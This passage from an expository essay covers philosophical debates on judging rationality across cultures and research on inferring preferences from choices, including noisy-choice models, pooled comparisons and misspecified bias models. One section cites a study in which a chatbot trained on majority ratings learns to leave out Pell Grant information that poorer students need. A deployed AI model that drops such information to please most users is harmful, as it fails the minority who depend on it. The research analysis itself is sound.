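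Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying competence also start from those intuitions and look for the simplest principles that fit. Cohen concludes that their theory of competence must be the same as the normative theory. If people had a different competence, their intuitions would differ too, and we would have to revise our norms to match, so he thinks human competence can't be faulty.

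Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but he blames inattention, limited memory and other failures of performance. He thinks a bad inference doesn't show that a person's underlying competence is faulty, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker has learned a faulty grammar. Stanovich and West found that errors on different tasks are correlated, which shows that not all errors are momentary lapses. This is weaker evidence against Cohen's view than it looks, because a poor memory is a lasting limit on performance and could cause errors on many tasks.

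Stich's main objection uses Cohen's own comparison with language. French and Korean speakers have different grammatical competences, so Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. The only answer he finds in Cohen is a brief suggestion that this competence may be innate. If competences do differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them. Treating each person's norms as right for that person would make a foolish inference correct for anyone who finds it natural. Siding with the majority would endorse common mistakes, such as neglecting regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

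Cohen's method is a form of reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s. People compare general rules with their judgments about particular inferences and adjust both until the two are consistent. Stich argues that a bad rule can survive this process. His example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number on a die becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up. Many people reason this way, and he thinks many would still endorse the rule after reflection.

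Henry Coppée, for example, wrote in his 1874 logic textbook that each time a face of a die fails to appear, its appearance becomes more certain. This is false, because after nine throws without a six, the chance of a six on the tenth is still one in six. A charitable reader might take him to mean that, before the first throw, a six is likely to appear at least once in ten throws, which is true (the chance is 84%). But that reading doesn't fit his words, because he describes the chance as growing with each failure.

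Stich and Nisbett once proposed restricting the method to experts. Stich later gave this up because a community of experts could also accept a bad rule, and people can choose a charismatic fool as their expert.

Cohen replied that anyone can in principle learn the correct rules, so no fallacy could survive full reflection. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, finds this implausible for people with severe cognitive impairments. However, he concedes that in any particular experiment, people may have misread the question or added premises of their own, and that it is often hard to separate competence from attention and memory. So Cohen's explanation may be right about many of the experiments, even though his proof that it must always be right fails. The proof shows at most that people's competence matches norms drawn from their own intuitions, and whether everyone shares the same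 competence is an empirical question.

### People with other standards

Cohen and others think that we can find out how people should reason by consulting intuitions. Stich objects by imagining a culture whose members reason very differently from us and also have different ideas about what good reasoning is. Their reasoning meets their standards as well as ours meets our own, so knowing that ours meets our standards doesn't help us decide which way of reasoning to use.

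Stich would compare ways of reasoning by their results, such as how well they help people predict events, control nature or live happily. He sees no value in having justified beliefs for its own sake, because our concept of justification is one of many similar concepts and we have it by historical accident. He says the same about true beliefs, which is harder to accept, since someone who wants to avoid poisonous mushrooms seems to need true beliefs about which ones are poisonous.

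Weinberg and colleagues developed the example of the imagined culture into an argument against basing norms on intuitions. Harvard University's *Experimental Challenges to Intuition, Pt. 1* (2007), a course handout, sets out the steps roughly as follows:

1. Intuitions about knowledge and justification differ significantly between cultures.
2. A method that relies on intuitions will therefore produce different norms in different cultures.
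3. Conflicting norms can't all be correct.
4. We have no good reason to favour the norms that one culture's intuitions produce.
5. So relying on intuitions can't be a way to discover the correct norms.

Stich's original argument needed only an imagined culture with different intuitions, and critics objected that such people were philosophical fictions. Weinberg and colleagues were not convinced, but they conceded for the sake of argument that actual intuitions might deserve more weight than merely possible ones, and offered their surveys as evidence that such people exist. Relying on surveys made the argument more persuasive but also easier to refute, and later surveys failed to find the cultural difference in judgments about Bob and the Buick.

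How much these failures matter depends on which claim they are meant to refute. If being justified simply means being in reflective equilibrium, the definition must hold in every possible case, so one possible person who reflects carefully and still accepts the gambler's fallacy is enough to refute it. But if intuitions are only supposed to be good evidence about how to reason, it takes actual disagreement between people to cast doubt on them. Similarly, we would distrust a thermometer if a second one in the same room gave a different reading, but not just because we can imagine that happening.

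| Claim | What would count against it | What the failed replications change |
|---|---|---|
| Believers must be largely rational | A possible believer who reasons badly | Nothing directly |
| Being justified means being in reflective equilibrium | A possible person who accepts a bad rule on reflection | Nothing |
| Everyone has the same reasoning competence | Actual differences in competence | Less reason to expect them between cultures |
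| Our intuitions are good evidence about how to reason | Actual people with conflicting intuitions | The best-known example of a cultural conflict is gone |

Actual cases still matter to the dispute about charity. A defender of charity can say that an imagined irrational believer is impossible, even if the story seems coherent. That is much harder to say about real people who hold conversations and run households. In the experiments comparing East Asians and Westerners, which seemed to provide such cases, the differences that have held up are mostly preferences between strategies that both groups can use, and nothing in them suggests that either group is far from rational. Errors within one population, as in the four-card task, are better evidence for Stich, and the failed cultural replications don't affect them.

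Ten years before the Rutgers surveys, Stich wrote that cultural diversity was only a way to make his point vivid. It mattered to him that alternatives to our standards exist, whether or not anyone uses them. This version of the argument survives the failed replications, but it is weaker. The existence of an alternative gives us a reason to ask whether our standards are any good. It doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because some alternatives may be plainly worse at everything we want from reasoning.

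People within a culture also disagree. Participants in the largest Gettier study split almost evenly over whether Gerald, who picked out a real building among fakes, knew it was real. A philosopher who appeals to "our" intuition about such a case has to explain whose intuition they mean.

Sosa suggested that such people may use "know" for different things, much as one person might rate cars by fuel economy and another by speed. His suggestion applies the principle of charity, since it makes both sides right by taking them to mean different things. The reply on the Harvard handout is that we would then need a reason to care about our concept of knowledge more than another group's. Sosa's interpretation also needs separate evidence. If two people agree about every other case and differ only about Gerald, it seems more likely that one of them has misjudged his case than that they mean different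 things by "know".

### The villagers and the white bears

In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave reasoning problems to people in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. In his best-known problem, he told them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears on Novaya Zemlya are. One man answered that he didn't know, because he had never seen them. Few people used the premises alone, and others mixed them with what they already knew, answered from experience or guessed.

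Later studies using similar problems replicated Luria's result. Kurvers (2017), in *Situated learning and logic*, lists these studies and reports how often people based their answers on the premises.

| Study | Non-literate adults | Literate adults |
|---|---|---|
| Luria, 1930s | 22.5% | 100% |
| Scribner, 1977 | 22.3% | 75% |
| Scribner and Cole, 1981 | 27% | 29% (Vai script), 50% (school) |
| Kurvers, 2002 | 20% | 68% |
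| Haan, 2007 | 14% | not given |
| Counihan, 2007 | 30% | 66% |

The figures are very similar for people who could not read, but they have at least three possible explanations. The villagers may have been unable to draw the conclusion, they may have been able to draw it but unwilling to vouch for something they had only heard from a stranger, or they may not have recognised what kind of question it was.

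When a problem is familiar, a right answer doesn't show that someone reasoned from the premises. A villager asked about a local crop may have already known the answer. Testing reasoning alone requires unfamiliar premises, but a careful person might refuse to rely on them.

Luria's question was also ambiguous. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks what colour the bears are wants to know about the bears. At school, pupils learn to answer questions whose answers the teacher already knows, by reasoning from what the teacher has just said. A man who has never been to school has little reason to assume that a visitor is asking that kind of question.

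Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner's research among the Vai of Liberia helps to separate the effects of reading and schooling, because some Vai adults learn to read a local script outside school. In the experiment that Kurvers lists, people who could read this script relied on the premises hardly more often than people who could not read at all, while those who had learned to read at school relied on them much more often. This suggests that experience with the kind of questions asked at school matters more than literacy. The result doesn't prove that school was the cause, because people who went to school may have differed in other ways, such as their contact with towns.

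Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, tested the explanations more directly by changing how they presented the problems. They compared adults who had never gone to school and could not read with adults who had limited schooling. Some problems had a premise about something unknown, and others had a premise that contradicted everyday experience. With only a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, as Luria's villagers had. People relied more on the premises when prompted to imagine that they were about a distant planet.

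If the villagers lacked the ability to draw the conclusion, it is difficult to explain why a story about another planet helped, since the story doesn't supply a missing logical rule. A more plausible explanation is that the story makes clear the question isn't about the real world, so participants can use the premises without vouching for them.

Studies of children support the same conclusion. In the three experiments of *Reality or Fantasy*, children reasoned better from premises that conflicted with their experience when the experimenter presented them as make-believe. This presentation mattered more than whether the children could see toys that matched the story. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) tested three groups of five-year-olds: middle-class schoolchildren in England, middle-class schoolchildren in Brazil, and poor Brazilian children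 who had never gone to school. Presenting the problems as fantasy eliminated the difference between the schooled and unschooled children. If unschooled five-year-olds can reason this way, unschooled adults probably can too.

Choosing between the other two explanations is harder, because setting a question on a distant planet both removes the need to vouch for anything and shows what kind of question it is. The man who said he had never seen the bears was giving a reason about evidence, and the Kpelle man who would not discuss Mr Smith gave a similar one. Some languages may even mark such a standard of evidence. Stich cites research by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo on the Yoruba of West Africa, who use *mo* for what a person has witnessed and *gbagbo* for beliefs that rest on inference or someone else's report. Dictionaries translate *mo* as "knowledge", but most of what we call scientific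 knowledge would not count as *mo*. If Hallen and Sodipo are right, this is a real difference in how people classify beliefs, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the Buick survey.

But the villagers can't have refused to rely on hearsay in general, since running a household means acting on what neighbours say about prices, weather and illness. They might reasonably trust a neighbour more than a visiting psychologist, but the large effect of schooling is easier to explain if the form of the question was also unfamiliar. A mixture of distrust and unfamiliarity seems most likely. Researchers could separate the two by having a trusted relative report the premises in one condition, which should reduce distrust, and letting people practise on similar problems in another, which should reduce unfamiliarity. Whichever condition helped more would suggest which obstacle was larger.

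Neither explanation covers everyone. Some villagers guessed, and others answered from experience without refusing anything. The answers from experience look more like belief bias, which is also common among university students. Adults with limited schooling showed the same tendency under the minimal prompt, so the villagers' answers are not a sign of an unusual kind of mind.

### Charity or a finding

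Luria's transcripts alone cannot justify the charitable reading, that the man was refusing to vouch for a stranger, though a philosopher who had read nothing else might prefer it because it makes the man rational. The experiments gave better grounds for it, because people answered differently when the setting was changed to a distant planet. That change should not have made a difference if the villagers had been unable to draw the conclusion. If people had gone on answering from experience, the charitable reading would have failed.

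So the conclusion that the villagers weren't illogical is an empirical finding, although charity may have led researchers to look for it. The principle was useful there as a rule for choosing which hypothesis to test first. Davidson and Dennett treated it instead as a condition for having beliefs, which can't turn out to be wrong in a particular case the way such a rule can.

The case also doesn't tell us whether interpreters should assume rationality or similarity. We can easily imagine refusing to vouch for something we haven't seen, as a witness would if a lawyer asked her the colour of a car in a street she had never visited. Stich's principle, which assumes similarity, therefore leads to the same reading as charity. The two lead to different readings only when people make errors that we recognise as our own, as in the four-card task, and there Stich's principle fits better.

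### What interpretation takes for granted

Defenders of charitable interpretation can reply that the experiments used to challenge it also rely on it. To report that some students sorted the Venus and Saturn animals by resemblance, researchers had to assume that the students understood the instructions, wanted to answer correctly and pressed the button for Venus because they thought the animal came from Venus. The researchers could identify a difference in strategy only by assuming that the students had this much in common.

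Critics can accept all of this, because it shows only that the students met some minimal standard of rationality, which Stich already grants. People who meet that standard may still reason badly about probability or evidence. Someone can follow instructions, remember rules and explain his choices, and still believe after careful thought that dice rolls have to even out.

Davidson's defenders also argue, more fundamentally, that we can't describe a difference in reasoning until we have interpreted the people involved. When we say that a villager declined to draw a conclusion about bears, we have already translated his words, decided that he was talking about bears and taken "I don't know" as a sincere answer. We could do that only by assuming he agreed with us about a great many ordinary things. If we gave up that assumption, we would lose the evidence that he reasons differently.

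This does show that interpretation has to start by assuming a good deal of agreement. But an interpreter can revise that assumption later, one belief at a time, as we do when we learn that a friend is superstitious about the number thirteen. Thagard and Nisbett allow for this, since they think evidence can justify translating a particular remark as absurd. An interpreter can also start by assuming that people are like us, rather than that they are rational. This provides just as much initial agreement and leaves room for the mistakes we make ourselves.

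This leaves the possibility of minds so different that we could not interpret them as having beliefs at all. No experiment has found such a mind, but experiments of this kind probably couldn't, because a researcher who could make no sense of a participant's answers would most likely record them as guesses or failed comprehension checks. Checks like those in the largest Gettier study, which remove careless and confused participants, would also remove anyone who reasoned this differently.

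## Theorems and simulations on inferring preferences from people who reason differently

People in conversation can start by assuming that others are much like them and correct that assumption later. A program that infers preferences from choices must instead be given its assumptions as a formula before it starts. This makes the method rigid, but it also lets researchers prove what people's choices can and can't reveal about them.

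### The noisy-choice model

The usual formula is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. People tend to choose what they value more, and they make fewer mistakes when the options differ a lot. The chance that someone chooses an option is proportional to

exp(β × value),

where β is the consistency parameter. With two options, A and B, whose values are *v*(A) and *v*(B), the chance of choosing A is

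*P*(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(*v*(A) − *v*(B)))).

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. When A is worth 1 more than B, someone with β = 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time and someone with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time.

In this formula, β and value appear only multiplied together, so choices reveal only their product. A woman with β = 2 who values A by 1 more than B chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a man with β = 1 who values A by 2 more. We could not tell them apart from any number of choices between A and B. For the same reason, we could not tell a group that chooses less consistently from one that cares less about the options. This matters in practice because l'Haridon and Vieider found that the noise in people's answers varied considerably between countries.

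The problem is milder within one person. If a woman chooses A over B 62% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the second difference in value is four times the first, whatever her β is. This assumes her β is the same for both choices. If she finds A and B harder to compare than B and C, her choices between A and B will be noisier, and the inferred ratio will be wrong.

### How a consistent minority can outvote a majority

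Differences in consistency distort inferred preferences more when an analyst pools choices from many people. Suppose 60% of a population slightly prefer A but choose erratically, while the other 40% prefer B by the same amount and choose reliably.

| | Share of people | Value of A minus value of B | β | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Second group | 40% | −1 | 2 | 12% |
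| Everyone | 100% | | | 42% |

The overall share of choices for A is 0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.119, or about 0.42. Most people prefer A, and its average value is higher by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but an analyst who fits a single β to everyone will conclude that people prefer B. With β set to 1, B appears to be worth about 0.32 more than A. Collecting more choices would make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

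The mistake arises because the first group's erratic choices partly cancel out. When β and the difference in value are small, a group's rate of choosing A differs from 50% by about a quarter of β times the difference in value. Pooling therefore weights each person's preference by how consistently they choose. In this example, A would win the pooled vote only if the first group's β were above about 1.1.

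In the Dutch panel that Choi and colleagues studied, people with less education or lower incomes made less consistent choices. If these people also want different things from others, a pooled estimate will give their wishes too little weight, even when every group is fully represented in the data.

Recording who made each choice removes part of the problem. With enough choices from each person, the analyst can see that 60% of people lean towards A. But this count ignores how much people care, and accounting for that requires comparing values between people.

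### What comparing values between people assumes

If we multiply all of a person's values by ten and divide their β by ten, the model predicts exactly the same choices. A person's choices therefore don't fix the unit in which we measure their values. To add up values across people, an analyst has to bring in a common unit from outside the data.

An analyst could assume that everyone has the same β, so that people who choose more reliably count as caring more. With β = 1 for everyone, the differences in value are 0.5 in the first group and −2 in the second. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, so B wins. The analyst could instead assume that the best and worst options are equally far apart in value for everyone. The average is then 0.2, so A wins. The analyst could also ask how much people would pay to get their favourite, but that treats a dollar as equally important to rich and poor.

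The same choices therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the unit. More data about choices can't settle which unit is right, because the disagreement is partly about what fairness requires.

### Pooled comparisons as votes

Pooling people's answers can also mislead when each person is perfectly consistent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied programs that fit one scale of values to many people's comparisons, as developers do when they train chatbots on users' ratings. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer.

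They proved that fitting the Boltzmann model to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is essentially the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often.

For example, suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If nobody had been asked about C, the model would have ranked A first. The result depends on which comparisons people see, including comparisons with an option that nobody likes best.

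This also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same incentive.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. As an invented illustration, suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes and 10 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out.

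Now suppose the information is worth only 2 to the poorer students. Its average value falls to −0.4, but every comparison comes out the same. No method that uses only these comparisons could tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result in general. If poorer students sometimes chose by mistake, their error rate would give a clue to how much they care, but only to an analyst who knew their β and could tell which students they were.

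Pooling does work when hidden differences affect every option in the same way, like random noise with the same spread. The fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average value. But differences between groups often vary by option. A group may care intensely about one option, as the poorer students did, and be close to everyone else on the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a method that estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single number. In a simulation, they gave options values from 0 to 1, but a hidden coin toss either doubled the value of any option above 0.8 or reduced it to zero. These risky options still had the highest average values. By Borda count, though, the option with an average value of 1 ties with a safe option worth only 0.45. The standard method's estimates closely followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly showed that values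 varied widely above 0.8.

That is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show what causes the variation. Two groups with different preferences can produce the same spread as one group with erratic judgment, and the method treats both as hidden context.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

All these calculations assume that we know roughly how values lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can learn from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

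Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can always define a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assumed that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour would not solve the problem.

For the same reason, we can't tell from people's choices whether loss aversion is a taste or an error. A woman who accepts a coin toss only if she could win at least twice what she could lose may dislike losses that much, or she may double them by mistake when she compares her options. Either way, she makes the same calculation before she chooses, so she would accept and refuse the same bets.

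Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. They showed that three absurd explanations are always close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
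- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

The three absurd explanations are simple because any full explanation of a person's behaviour lets us recover that behaviour by running the planner on the values. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest full explanation.

We can also take a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour and reverse both her values and how the planner treats them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program becomes only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore barely helps us distinguish a woman who wants to be healthy and mostly acts on it from one who wants to be ill and mostly acts against it. Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and a reversed planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants.

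Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it. One of their reasons is that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures, for which they cite *Culture and systems of thought*. That evidence is weaker now than when they wrote, but their other reasons don't depend on it. One of these is that a full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse.

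There is a technical loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Two examples are Davidson's principle of charity and Stich's rule that other people are similar to us. The theorem supports Davidson's claim that interpretation has to start from assumptions, but it doesn't show that we have to assume people are rational.

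### Different preferences or different biases

The result applies directly to comparisons between populations. Suppose people in one country accept a coin toss only if they could win at least 1.5 times what they could lose, while people in another country require at least 2.5 times what they could lose. At least two explanations fit this difference.

| Explanation | What people want | How they choose |
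|---|---|---|
| Shared way of choosing, different preferences | Losses matter 1.5 times as much as gains in the first country and 2.5 times in the second | Everyone does what is best by their own values |
| Shared preferences, different biases | Everyone cares equally about a dollar lost and a dollar gained | People exaggerate losses 1.5 times in the first country and 2.5 times in the second |

The explanations predict the same answer to every bet in both countries, and mixtures of them fit too. For example, everyone might dislike losses 1.5 times as much as they like gains, with people in the second country also exaggerating.

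The argument applies to any two populations that behave differently, not just to cases involving loss aversion. We can always say that both populations do exactly what they want and want different things. We can also assign both the same values, whatever we choose those to be, and give each population a planner that produces its behaviour. We can't rely on simplicity to decide between these explanations, because a short program can turn a description of the two behaviours into either one.

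A financial assistant should respect the second country's caution under the first explanation, but not necessarily under the second. Using one rationality model for everyone means choosing the first explanation in advance, while giving each population its own biases and the same values means choosing the second. Oprea tried to get around this problem with an experiment using riskless "mirrors", but we still have to assume that people prefer more money to less and that they make similar mistakes with and without risk. Choices can't prove either assumption, though both are plausible and experiments can make the second more or less credible.

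### Teaching programs about bias

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by considering only a few kinds of mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early example. Its program allowed for people having false beliefs or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. It multiplied the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience.

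They illustrated it with a simulated person walking through a small town to find lunch. In one episode, he sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. If he is "naive", meaning that he doesn't foresee temptation, this suggests that he valued the café more, because otherwise he would have gone straight to another donut shop closer to where he started. In another episode, a "sophisticated" person, who does foresee temptation, takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop.

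The researchers then gave the program three episodes in which someone chose donuts twice and the café once. It estimated a 59% probability that he preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that he preferred donuts. The 59% estimate rose when the researchers gave very erratic behaviour a lower initial probability, because random error became a less plausible explanation for the visit to the café.

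To check whether these conclusions were reasonable, Evans and colleagues showed people the same episodes. Of 50 people, 54% thought he preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people who each answer once, the 95% margin is about 14 points. The result is therefore compatible with an even split.

In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen him go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for his visit to the donut shop. Other participants, who had no such background, more often wrote that he hadn't known about the closer shop or that he liked the second one better. People's explanations therefore depended on what they already believed about him, as the impossibility result would lead us to expect.

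Agreement with human judgments is also a limited test of these programs. If people in one country share a mistaken idea about what makes others give in to temptation, a program that matches their judgments will reproduce the mistake. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to test such programs.

### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can lead to worse conclusions about a person's preferences than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but a program that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

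They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative values. Some of the people were short-sighted, some were too confident about where their moves would take them, and half also made random errors. The program inferred the values from their movements. The researchers then measured what share of the possible reward someone would earn by acting perfectly on the inferred values.

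| Method | Share of possible reward earned, on average |
|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known values | 90% |
| Learn planner and values together, starting from perfect choice | 86% |
| Learn planner and values together, with no starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But learning them required a neural network that only approximates how people plan, and the approximation made the results worse. For simulated people who chose perfectly, an exact model recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known values recovered about 87%.

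The last row illustrates the impossibility result. This version earned exactly the same low score for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that it left the values close to their random starting point and attributed all behavior to the planner. Yet it predicted people's moves on new grids better than any other version. For simulated people who gave in to temptation, it predicted 71% of moves, while the version that started from perfect choice predicted only 62% but earned 88% of the possible reward. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a program has correctly inferred what people want.

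One of the two successful methods starts from perfect choice, which assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other needs tasks in which we already know what they want, which is harder to arrange with real people than in a simulation. Shah and colleagues also assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Their program learned each kind of person separately, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the program had to learn one planner from people with different biases.

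### Mistaking a biased person for a noisy one

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much worse a program infers people's preferences when it uses the wrong model of how they reason. The study used simulated people because checking a program's conclusions about real people requires already knowing what they want. Even asking them directly would mean assuming that their answers are unbiased.

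The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible sets of values. The simulated people departed from rational choice in one of eight ways, such as exaggerating their control over events or planning only a few steps ahead. A program that treated systematically biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and guessed, because it became confident in the wrong answer. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed the large one further away. A program that assumes she is rational but noisy infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

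The program usually didn't need a perfect model, though. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias did much better than one that assumed noise, even when the strength of the bias was wrong. This is encouraging for work across cultures if populations have the same biases to different degrees, as the experiments on risk suggest, but less so if some groups follow strategies that nobody has thought to include.

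The researchers also found that the values of biased people can be easier to infer than those of rational people, if the program has the right model. In a simulated driving task with four possible sets of values, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the program could hardly improve on a one-in-four guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For these drivers, the program typically gave the correct values a probability of about 50%.

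Random errors can be informative in the same way. Someone who never makes a mistake chooses A whether it is slightly better or far better, while a noisy chooser's error rate shows how close the options are. But we can use this information only if we know how noisy the person is, which again requires separating β from value.

All these simulated people behaved consistently from start to finish, but real people often improve as they get used to a task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated people who were still learning. There were 25 possible sets of values, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. After watching 181 attempts by a learner, a program that assumed the person already knew the task gave the correct values a probability only slightly above 4%. Programs that allowed for learning often reached 20% or more, even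 when they assumed a slightly different kind of learning. Ignoring learning could distort comparisons between populations, because people who have rarely seen graphs or abstract tests may still be learning a task that others already know.

### How accurate a model has to be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

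A model of human behaviour can be almost perfect in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred preferences. For any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs very slightly from the model's predictions, but in exactly those actions. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in exactly the actions that were observed.

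The good news depends on an assumption about how values affect choices, which roughly rules out erratic reversals. If a man already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to him should never make him switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most

(2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour and *c* depends on how strongly values affect choices. Halving *D* therefore halves the largest possible average error.

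The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on *D* for a model with the wrong discount rate. Suppose a person who chooses between two actions discounts rewards by 5% at each step, but the model assumes 1%. With rewards between −1 and 1, the formula guarantees only that *D* is at most 320. Even a model that gave a 1% chance to something the person always does would have a *D* of about 4.6. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit.

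Their experiments were more reassuring. They simulated people who misjudged how their moves would turn out or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the model of their reasoning led to small errors in the inferred values. They then asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position a program had to infer. People failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed skilled piloting would tend to misjudge where they were trying to land. The program's estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

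This experiment provides only limited evidence about diversity because the researchers combined all ten people's flights into a single imitation of human play. They tested a model of the average player but did not test whether it suited each person.

The guarantee depends on *D*, which measures how well the model predicts a person's behaviour given what that person really wants. An analyst who doesn't know what the person wants can't calculate *D*. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data were enough to identify the values once the model was right. Their result shows that better models of people help, but it doesn't establish which of two models is better when both predict equally well.

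In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked exactly which mistakes in a model of behaviour are harmless. A program that observes one person, has unlimited data and assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly rank every possible course of action from best to worst, even if it has the wrong β. This is the only mistake in its model of behaviour that never changes the full ranking.

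If the program only has to identify the best course of action, the Boltzmann model tolerates a much wider range of behaviour. The best action in each situation just has to be the one the person takes most often. Random carelessness meets this condition, but many biases don't. Someone who usually gives in to temptation, for example, takes the worse action most often. A program that assumes people always choose perfectly is even more fragile, because no error in the model is guaranteed to be harmless.

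Skalse and Abate's program observes one person, so a wrong β stretches or shrinks all of that person's values equally and leaves their order unchanged. When a program pools people with different βs, the error changes how much each person counts. This can reverse the order, as in the example where pooling reversed a population's preference.

Other mistakes can do harm even with one person. Skalse and Abate proved that if a program assumes the wrong discount rate, or the wrong consequences of actions, none of the standard models can guarantee the right answer. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a treat worth 10 to her now and a garden that will take five years to grow. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, the finished garden must be worth about 17 to her. A program that assumes 1% would put it at 10.5. If it had to choose for her between a finished garden and something worth 12, it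 would wrongly pick the second.

These theorems require a perfect ranking or exactly the right best action, so they don't show how much a small error matters. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) derives exact conditions for the errors that a wide class of models can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which brings together several earlier papers, notes that there has been little research on the subject, although the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications.

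The discount rate is probably a more serious problem than β for work across populations. A researcher with many choices from each person can rank that person's options correctly without knowing how consistent the person is. But discounting also varies between people and countries, and some apparent impatience is a response to inflation or poverty. A program that assumes one discount rate for everyone could therefore misjudge what people want even if it analysed each person separately.

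## Fitting one choice model to data from many people

An analyst who doubts that one discount rate suits everyone could estimate a separate rate for each person. But most people in a data set make only a few choices, and an estimate based on a few choices is mostly noise. Researchers have several ways around this problem, so "one model for everyone" can mean any of the following:

- One formula with the same parameters for everyone. For example, everyone weights losses 1.94 times as heavily as gains.
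- One formula with parameters that vary by person or group. Everyone multiplies losses by some λ, but λ may be 1.5 for one person and 2.5 for another.
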